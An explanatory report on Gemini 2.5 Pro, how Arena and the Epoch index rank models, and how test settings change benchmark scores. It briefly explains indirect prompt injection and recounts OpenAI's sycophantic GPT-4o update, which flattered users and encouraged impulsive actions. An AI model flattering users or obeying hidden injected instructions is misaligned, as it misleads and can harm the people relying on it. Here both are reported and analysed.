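# Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 2025 benchmark race: what leaderboard rankings do and do not show about safety

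## What was the 2025 benchmark race, and where did Gemini 2.5 Pro stand in it?

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, on 25 March 2025. It went straight to first place on Arena, about 40 points ahead of the next model. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), also reported scores of 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

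A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring answers. A leaderboard is a public list that ranks models by their benchmark scores or by users' votes. During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek released new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) weeks apart, and they typically announced each one with a table comparing its scores with those of rivals. In this report, "the benchmark race" means that contest.

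### The tests and the launch scores

Four benchmarks besides Arena come up again and again in the announcements of that year.

- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them at graduate level and tried to make them hard to answer with a web search. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0%.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 problems with whole-number answers, and there are two papers a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.0% on the 2024 problems and 86.7% on those of 2025.
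- Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of questions from hundreds of subject experts, who aimed at the edge of what specialists know. The 18.8% was the best result at the time for a model working without tools such as web search.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass. It works through a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions for a task in many steps, and Google described its scaffold only as a "custom agent setup".

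Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model (Google calls it a "thinking model"), which means it writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The first examples were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024. The extra steps help most with mathematics, science and programming, the subjects that the four benchmarks test.

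Gemini 2.5 Pro's Arena lead was unusually large. Interconnects' *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI* says a new leader is normally barely ahead, and ranks the jump as the second biggest in Arena's history. The lead was still modest in absolute terms. Arena points work roughly like chess ratings, so a 40-point lead means that users prefer the leader's answer in about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons. The lead also shrank quickly. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, a DeepLearning.AI news item published soon after the launch, listed the model at 1437, compared with 1406 for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o dated 26 March and 1402 for xAI's Grok 3.

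Google wrote that the model led "common benchmarks by meaningful margins". The DeepLearning.AI item found Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of five selected rivals on seven of twelve benchmarks. R&D World discussed some of the exceptions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified, 6.5 points higher than Gemini, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% to Gemini's 52.9% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Grok 3 also scored higher on AIME 2025, with 93.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, with 84.8%, but both figures came from multiple attempts with one answer chosen from among them, while Gemini's came from a single attempt. The gap on AIME amounts to two problems out of thirty. Overall, Google had the strongest all-round model that week.

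### A year of releases

The table lists some of the main releases from January to November 2025. Its dates and scores come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, except for the release dates of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Epoch AI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March, six days after its launch, and Grok 3 to 9 April, although Google was already comparing its model with a beta version of Grok 3 in March.

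| Date in 2025 | Developer | Model | Epoch index | New record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | |
| February | xAI | Grok 3 | 139.1 | |
| 24 February | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | |
| 27 February | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | |
| 25 March | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | yes |
| 6 April | Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | |
| 16 April | OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | yes |
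| 22 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | |
| 9 July | xAI | Grok 4 | 146.9 | |
| 7 August | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | yes |
| 29 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | yes |

The index in the fourth column, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. The units mean nothing by themselves. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Its statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of the models tested on it, and hard benchmarks are more informative about the strongest models. The index does not use ratings like Arena's, so it is a useful check on Arena. Epoch AI acknowledges one weakness, which is that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks and so raise its index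 score above what its general capability warrants.

The two measures often put different models first, and GPT-4.5 is the clearest example. About a week after its release it was at the top of most Arena categories, as Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reported. On the index it ranks below DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's own o1 from the previous December, all of which are reasoning models, unlike GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on both measures in March, so its claim to the top was better founded than most. Its lead on the index is probable but not certain, because Epoch AI's 90% range for the model, 142.6 to 147.3, slightly overlaps the range of 140.9 to 143.7 for o1, the previous record holder.

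The name "Gemini 2.5 Pro" also covers three distinct models, so a score attributed only to that name could belong to any of them. Google released an experimental version in March, a preview on 6 May, a second preview on 5 June and a stable version on 17 June, which had "no changes from the 06-05 preview", according to Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*. The May preview entered the index in fourth place of 114 models, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025)*. Its score was slightly below that of the March version, but the ranges overlap widely, so it may not have been a step back. For the June preview, Google announced a gain of 24 points on Arena, to 1470, which kept the model in first place there. Google also said it had improved the style and formatting of answers in response to complaints about the previous version. The June preview ranked third of 120 models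 on the index, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)*.

Google ended the year's sequence much as it had begun its own run in March, with a new model at the top of the rankings. Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, took the index record and at launch led Arena's lists for text, web development and vision. DeepLearning.AI headlined its account *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, fairly suggesting that the lead might not last.

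### How long a first place lasts

OpenAI's o3 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on the index on 16 April 2025, 22 days after Gemini's launch. Between the end of March and the middle of November, six models held the record, four from OpenAI and two from Google. Gemini 3 Pro then kept it for 23 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December. By comparison, GPT-4 held the record for roughly a year from March 2023. o1 held it for a little over three months, the second-longest period in Epoch AI's data, which run to June 2026.

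Gemini 2.5 Pro then fell steeply in the rankings. The March version ranked first of 99 models at its release, but by late 2026 Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)* listed it as 106th of 248, tied with seven others. Arena (2026) placed Gemini 2.5 Pro 95th of 427 on its text list of 22 November 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, a year after its own success, was 24th. Top benchmark scores have also risen. Epoch AI now lists bests of 97% on GPQA Diamond, 83% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Humanity's Last Exam, where the record was once 18.8%.

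The March model's rank fell to 106th because more than a hundred stronger models came out, not because the model got worse. It could still do everything, useful or harmful, that it could do at launch. A rank gives a model's position among its competitors on one date, so assessing a hazard requires measuring the model itself.

As of early December 2026, different rankings put different models first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November with a score of 1527. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record on the Epoch index but was eighth on Arena. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put its Epoch score at 174, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, although *Evaluating Recent Model Releases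 on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called it bad at software engineering.

These positions are no more settled than those of 2025. In the first week of September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Arena with 1507 points, two more than the runner-up and well inside the margin of error, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese digest of Arena's lists. Eleven weeks later it was sixth. The leader can also vary by subject within a single organisation's data. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra held the index record, it also held the mathematics record with 170, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

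### Four things people mean by a "safe" model

Neither Arena's text leaderboard nor the Epoch index measures safety, though readers may assume that a model called "the best" is also safe. Part of the confusion is that "safe" has at least four meanings in discussions of AI, and evidence that a model is safe in one sense may not be evidence that it is safe in another.

A model can be safe because it has little dangerous capability, meaning few abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks. An old, weak model that cannot write a working attack program is safe in this sense even if it behaves badly. A high rank is, if anything, a reason to worry more about this kind of safety, because finding and fixing software faults draws on much of the same knowledge as exploiting them, and GDPx rewards good performance in fields that include cybersecurity and biology.

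Propensity is how a model tends to behave when it has a choice, as opposed to what it is able to do. Suppose a company lets a model manage its servers. The model may be able to delete the backups but never do so. Another model with the same skill might delete them because that is the quickest way to free disk space and finish the job. The two could have identical scores on every test named above.

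Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Google's *Gemini 2.5* update of May 2025 was concerned with safety in roughly this sense when it called the 2.5 models "our most secure model family to date". It based this on better protection against indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or document that it will later read. This is a real improvement over Google's own earlier models against one kind of attack, but it doesn't show how the models behave when nobody is attacking them. Safeguards and propensity overlap, since a developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Testing how the model responds to ordinary requests measures its propensity to refuse, while testing whether a determined user can get around the refusal measures the safeguard.

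The fourth meaning concerns the developer. A company acts responsibly if it tests a model for dangers before release, publishes what it found, and delays or restricts the release when the results are bad. Companies usually publish the findings in a model card, a document describing the model, its limits and its safety testing. These practices do not make a model harmless, and a careless company may release a harmless one by luck. They are valuable because they let other people check a model's safety. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top of Arena, Google had not yet published a report on its safety testing, so outsiders who wanted to know what harm the model could do, how it behaved or how well its safeguards held had to run the tests themselves.

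## How does a ranking by users' votes come about, and what can move it?

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40-point lead at launch came from thousands of votes. For each vote, Arena sends a visitor's prompt to two models that it chooses and labels their answers only A and B. The visitor reads both answers, can ask follow-up questions, and then picks one answer, calls it a tie or marks both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes.

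Blind voting prevents a famous name from swaying voters. Visitors also write their own prompts, so developers cannot look up the questions in advance, as they can with many fixed tests. But the voters are volunteers, and their interests shape the ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the organisers' paper on their method, reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, with 77% of conversations in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed outside study of the site, found that the English share was under 60% a year later and that users lean towards software developers. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention Star Trek and none mentions Chaucer. Voters need no expertise in the subject they ask about and may well prefer a wrong answer that reads nicely.

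### From votes to a score

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players of games. It gives every model one number, the Arena score. If model A's score is d points higher than model B's, then the chance that A wins a vote against B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

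A model with a 40-point lead should win about 56% of the votes, counting each tie as half a win, because 1/(1 + 10^(−40/400)) is 0.557. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and one of 400 points to 91%. These chances depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change none of them, so a score of 1470 can't be interpreted without the other models' scores.

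*SciArena* (2025), a paper on a similar site for scientific questions, follows Arena's method and counts half of the ties as wins for each model. The leader's 56% therefore includes half of the ties. If a quarter of the votes are ties, the leader wins nearly 58% of the rest. Arena's published code has also treated "both are bad" as a tie, so two terrible answers affect the scores in the same way as a tie between two excellent ones.

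A program finds the scores by searching for the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. Beating a strong opponent raises a score more than beating a weak one. The method can also compare models that have never met. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, the method puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. Arena began with Elo, the chess rating system, which updates after every game, so its scores depend on the order of the games. Arena switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) confirms that it still uses that method, with the scores converted to Elo's range.

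The prediction about A and C holds only if the votes come from similar conditions. Singh and colleagues illustrated the problem by simulating four models and two kinds of task, with users mostly setting the first kind at the start and the second kind later. When they withdrew one model halfway, the final order of the four differed from the order when all of them stayed in. Arena also withdraws models, and the study found that 205 of 243 had almost stopped appearing in votes by spring 2025, while the official list of retired models had 47 names.

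Each score also has a confidence interval, a range that allows for luck in which votes came in. For evenly matched models, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so halving the error, and with it the interval, takes four times as many votes. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the list, the standard error is 11 points, and the usual 95% interval is about 22 points either way. With 3,000 votes, the standard error falls to 6.3 points and the interval to about 12 points either way.

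Arena uses these intervals to calculate what it calls a rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By this standard, many first places are ties, though a 40-point lead is normally large enough to rule out a tie. The intervals account only for chance in the votes, not for unrepresentative voters or for a developer who chose which of several scores to publish.

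### What Arena filters out and adjusts for

A user who wants to help a particular model can try to identify it before voting. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, showed that this can be as easy as asking the model who it is. Arena discards votes from such conversations, which make up less than 4% of the total, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It also limits how often the most repeated prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes, and since September 2025 it has dropped users with statistically odd voting patterns. These filters deal with the cruder attempts, but *Leaderboard Hacking* argues that any ranking built on Bradley–Terry can be manipulated, even when its operators are impartial.

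Honest voters have habits that can distort a ranking too. They tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type, partly regardless of what the answers say. Arena introduced style control in August 2024 to separate this preference from the rest. For each vote, the program records how much the two answers differ in length and in the amount of each kind of formatting. It then estimates the models' scores and the effects of style together:

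log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + (effect of style × difference in style)

A style-controlled score estimates how a model would do against a rival whose answers had the same length and formatting. In Arena's first analysis, length had by far the largest effect. Arena later made style control the default for its main text list. When it added a list for search models in August 2025, it used Bradley–Terry scores without style control, because style affected those votes differently.

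The same technique can correct for other biases. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons, and found two new biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the developer whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the calculation.

Style control has two weaknesses. It takes away deserved credit when an answer is longer because it contains something useful, such as a warning about a drug interaction. It also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure. Flattery and false confidence are harder to measure than length, so a model that wins votes by flattering users keeps most of that advantage.

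### The dispute over private testing

Developers can test a model on Arena under a codename before they release it, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appeared as "nebula". Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues ran a script that collected 5,864 comparisons (Arena calls them battles) and asked each model who had made it. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, including nebula. A few of these attributions may be wrong because they rely on the models' own answers. The rest of the study draws on 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers.

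The main complaint in "The Leaderboard Illusion" is that a developer could test many variants, publish the best score and never reveal the others. The paper's summary puts the gain at about 100 points for the best of 10 variants, but its main text gives about 50 points for the best of 20. Arena replied that the gain is around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Both sides had something at stake. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena has since raised $150 million from investors on its reputation for trustworthy rankings.

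The figures differ so much mainly because the two sides calculated different things. Arena considered identical variants. Suppose a developer submits the same model ten times under ten codenames, and each copy gets 3,000 votes. Each measured score is the true score plus a chance error, with a standard error of 6.3 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 10 points, above the true score by chance. The highest of 50 would be about 14 points above it. That is close to Arena's 11, and to the 17.7 that Singh and colleagues give for this case in an appendix, using an approximation that somewhat overestimates the effect.

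The effect of this kind of luck fades once the model is public, because the developer can no longer pick among results and new votes dilute the old ones. After another 3,000 votes, the 10 points shrink to about 5, and after another 27,000, to about 1.

Real variants differ, however. One may write longer answers, another may be warmer or refuse less often, and voters will like some better than others. Singh and colleagues use a standard deviation of 20 points between variants as an example. The table compares the two cases, with 3,000 votes per variant. Its figures come from the standard formula for the highest of several random draws.

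| Variants tested | Expected gain if identical | Expected gain if they differ | Part of the latter due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points | 4 points |

When the variants differ, most of the gain is real because voters do prefer the chosen variant to the average one, and new votes will not remove that part. The gain depends almost entirely on how much the variants differ, and Arena was right to object, in *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the critics had chosen the size of that difference themselves. To gain 100 points from ten variants, a developer would need their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, which seems a lot for versions of one model.

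Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site. They submitted the same small Cohere model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069. The gap was well within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is less likely to be due to chance, but one pair of models is weak evidence of how much variants usually differ.

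Arena holds that a benchmark is for helping developers find their best model. But votes measure only what voters like on a quick reading, so a developer who picks from 27 variants by Arena score gets the one voters like most, whether for its accuracy or its charm. Choosing among variants may also be unfair to a developer with only one submission. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several variants. But it also promised to "explicitly state" this in a future version, which suggests that the existing rules had not made it clear.

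The two sides also disagreed about shares of Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data, OpenAI 20.4%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9% between them. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the study has a separate category for open-weight models, which anyone can download but which have restrictive licences. It puts their share at 29.7%. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The shares of Google and OpenAI are the same whichever total is used.

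Arena's data matters because developers can train on it. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with Arena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, the copies' win rates against a fixed opponent were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at the kind of prompt Arena users write without getting better at other things. It doesn't show how many Arena points such training is worth because, as Arena pointed out, an AI model judges ArenaHard, not human voters. Some developers apparently do train on Arena chats, and Bansal and Maini name Google's own Gemma models as an example.

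### Llama 4 Maverick and the rules since then

Meta provided the clearest example of tuning for votes a few weeks before the study came out. When it released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. With style control, the same version ranked fifth. Arena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version, which showed long, chatty answers full of emoji. When Arena added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

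In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". Arena blamed Meta's interpretation of its policy and promised to tighten the policy. The votes were counted correctly and users did like the experimental version, but the mistake was to apply its score to another model with the same name.

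*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) sets out Arena's rules for developers that want a score before their model is public. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and must make the model available within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public one. Arena labels any score based on votes from before the release "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in, though the policy does not specify how many.

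The label is a good remedy for luck, but it doesn't stop developers from selecting the variant that best suits voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to cap the number of private variants, suggesting three at a time, and to publish every result, but Arena adopted neither proposal. Developers may still test as many variants as the system can handle. Arena gives them the results privately and shares conversations from the tests to help them improve their models. Up to 80% of comparisons may include an unreleased model. The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message), which gave them another way to adjust tone for voters. The sentence allowing this does not appear in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and probably later version of the policy.

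### Did Gemini 2.5 Pro improve elsewhere as its Arena score rose?

The three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro make it possible to compare votes with other tests. The benchmark figures below come from Google's tables and are for single attempts. The Arena score for May is the June score minus the 24-point gain Google announced.

| | March | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena score | 1437 | about 1446 | 1470 |
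| Humanity's Last Exam | 18.8% | 17.8% | 21.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.0% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| SimpleQA | 52.9% | 50.8% | 54.0% |

In May all four benchmark scores fell, while the Arena score held steady or rose a little. Arena recalculates every score as votes arrive, so a difference of 9 points between scores from different weeks means little. Most of the benchmark falls are also small. One percentage point on GPQA Diamond is two questions, and the drop on AIME is about one problem in thirty. The fall on SimpleQA is stronger evidence of a real decline, because that test has more than 4,000 questions and the May version got roughly 90 fewer right. Google had concentrated on programming, and the May version improved from 70.4% to 75.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. It seems to have become better at code at the expense of a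 little factual recall, and that loss did not show in the Arena score.

In June everything in the table rose above its March level, so the 24-point gain did not come at the expense of these abilities. Part of it may still come from presentation, since Google had also changed the style and structure of the answers. By the formula, 24 points means that voters prefer the June version in about 53 or 54 of every 100 comparisons with its predecessor. The real margin may be a little wider. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model are 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. They explain that near-copies give mostly the same answers, so voters decide on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but it affects the comparison a developer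 cares about most, between its new version and its old one.

SWE-bench Verified is hard to fit into the table because the June results gave two figures, 59.6% for a single attempt and 67.2% for multiple attempts, while the earlier tables gave one each, 63.8% and 63.2%. The model appears to have become better or worse at repairing software depending on which June figure is used.

Some users complained that the June version was more flattering than the March one and opened its replies by praising the question. None of these tests measures flattery. The complaints are anecdotes, and other users liked the new version, but a vote-based ranking could plausibly encourage flattery.

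### What voters reward

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents a toolkit for finding which traits of an answer go with winning a vote, and compares Arena data with other collections of human judgements. Arena voters did not noticeably favour answers that were less harmful or that raised ethical considerations. They also did not seem to favour polite answers, unlike the raters in the other collections.

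Part of the reason is what people ask. Ethical considerations were relevant to 19% of the Arena comparisons and structured formatting to 71%. In PRISM, a collection that focuses on contested values, ethical considerations were relevant to 48%. When someone asks for help with a spreadsheet formula, neither model has an opportunity to be dangerous, so the vote doesn't measure danger. When a request is harmful, the voter is usually the person who made it, and may well mark down a refusal. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index to measure conduct separately. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions of multi-step work and checks for failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

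A ranking that ignores a trait does not directly harm it, but training a model on users' approval can. OpenAI has described one such case. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised safety concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

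OpenAI traced the problem to several changes in training. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought each change had looked helpful by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which until then had limited sycophancy. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them, and a model trained on enough of these ratings learns to agree.

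The checks before release did not stop it. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI collected the feedback in this case from its own product, not from Arena votes, and used it directly in training. A developer who picks a variant by its Arena score applies a weaker form of the same pressure. Unlike someone pressing thumbs-up in ChatGPT, Arena voters see two answers. If one flatters them and the other disagrees with them, they at least have a reason to wonder which is right.

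## How much do evaluation settings change a benchmark score?

Even on a test with an answer key, a model's score depends on how the tester runs it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two June scores on SWE-bench Verified, 59.6% and 67.2%, differ because Google used different evaluation settings. These settings are everything about a test run except the model and the tasks, including the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the program that marks the answers. Some settings barely affect a score, while others change it by more than the usual gap between rival models.

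### From one question to a percentage

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. It is a convenient example because Epoch AI publishes its full instructions to the model, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives enough detail to follow one problem from the prompt to the published score.

The prompt tells the model that it can think aloud, run Python code and submit one answer when it is confident, and recommends making a plan and checking the answer before submitting. Other testers word their prompts differently, even for much simpler tests. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts, only two of which included an instruction to think step by step.

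The tester also chooses a sampling temperature. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next token (a word or part of a word) from candidates to which it has assigned probabilities. At temperature 0 it picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. The four programs used default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Epoch AI uses each developer's default. It also tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, and got average scores from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond. Because the benchmark has only 198 questions, a spread of that size could be due to chance. Prompt wording and temperature therefore probably matter little for current reasoning models on multiple-choice questions.

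The thinking budget, a limit on how many tokens the model may use, matters more. On FrontierMath, the model has to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the run ends at a million. Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. In an experiment described in Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, larger thinking budgets gave significantly higher accuracy on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

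The model also uses tools through the scaffold. Epoch AI's scaffold for FrontierMath, for example, runs the model's Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and returns only what the code prints, so the model gets no result if its code lacks a print command. Tools can add a lot to a score. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% without tools. Deep Research, an agent that Google built on the same model to browse the web, scored 26.9%, and 32.4% with more computing power.

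On FrontierMath, the model submits a short Python function, and a grading program runs it and compares the result with the stored answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a grading fault in one of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, and gave the point to five configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models. Each problem is worth about 2 percentage points of the published score. Some benchmarks, such as SimpleQA, use a second language model to grade answers, and the choice of that model can affect the score noticeably.

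Finally, Epoch AI adds up the points and divides by the number of problems, which was 290 for the main private set. It first has to decide how to count problems that the model never finished. When it tested the June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of the 290 runs still failed after at least ten retries because of errors in Google's API, the connection through which outside programs use the model. Epoch AI marked all 21 wrong and published a score of 10%. If the model would have solved those problems at the same rate as the rest, the errors lowered its score by less than one percentage point. A later run did not have these errors.

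In Google's own comparison table, Claude Opus 4 scored 16.1% on MRCR-V2, a test of retrieving details from long texts, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39.1%. According to a note under the table, Opus ran without thinking and the API refused some requests. The 16.1% is therefore weak evidence of how well Opus handles long texts.

### One attempt or many

In single-attempt testing, the model answers each question once and the grader marks that answer. The average mark is called pass@1, and testers may repeat the whole test several times to measure it more accurately. In multiple-attempt testing, the model answers each question several times, and testers can turn those answers into one mark in different ways.

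The most generous rule counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If the model has a chance p of success each time, and the attempts are independent, it fails every time with probability (1 − p)^k. So

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The formula applies to a single task and can mislead if p is an average over a benchmark. A model that always solves 5 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 95 also averages 5%, but extra attempts do not raise its score.

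Whether this rule is reasonable depends on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with 50 proposed repairs, one of which works, still has to find the right one, but someone breaking into a server knows at once when an attempt has worked. The number of attempts is therefore especially important in tests of cyberattack skills.

Majority voting does not require anyone to recognise the right answer. The model answers each problem, say, 64 times, and its most common final answer is the one scored. This filters out scattered errors but reinforces mistakes the model makes consistently. If the model gets a problem right 40% of the time and makes its most common mistake 20% of the time, the right answer will beat that mistake in about 98% of votes. If it is right 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 50% of the time, the right answer will win only about 3% of votes.

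Google scored SWE-bench Verified differently. Its scaffold produced several complete repairs, Gemini ranked them by its own judgement, and only the top one went to the grader. For the same repairs, this score cannot be higher than one that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, because Gemini can pick a working repair only if it has produced one.

### Comparing SWE-bench scores

Google's report gives both kinds of score for its own models and for Anthropic's.

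| Model | Single attempt | Multiple attempts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.6% | 19.7% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.3% | 34.2% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 60.3% | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% | 67.2% | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7.6 points from multiple attempts, which is 38 more solved tasks out of 500. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller and cheaper model, did slightly better with multiple attempts than Pro did with one. Claude Sonnet 4 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 13 points when both models are measured the same way. The lead shrinks to 5.5 points if Sonnet's single-attempt score is compared with Pro's multiple-attempt score, and grows to 20.6 if the settings are swapped.

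Google took its rivals' figures from their own announcements, and warned that all such scores are "computed using different scaffoldings and infrastructure, and aren't directly comparable". The warning is justified. Epoch AI calls the scaffold the biggest single influence on agent scores, and reports that changing only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. Scaffolds could in principle account for most of a 13-point gap, but that seems unlikely here, since Google had every reason to give its own model a good scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4 was probably better at these tasks, though the margin is uncertain.

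The 63.8% from March is harder to interpret, because Kavukcuoglu did not describe the custom scaffold or say how many attempts the model had. The June report describes a scaffold with tools for navigating the code, editing files and running tests, and gives the temperature as 1. Assuming the March scaffold was the same, the model's score fell by 4.2 points by June if the March figure was for a single attempt, or rose by 3.4 points if it was for multiple attempts.

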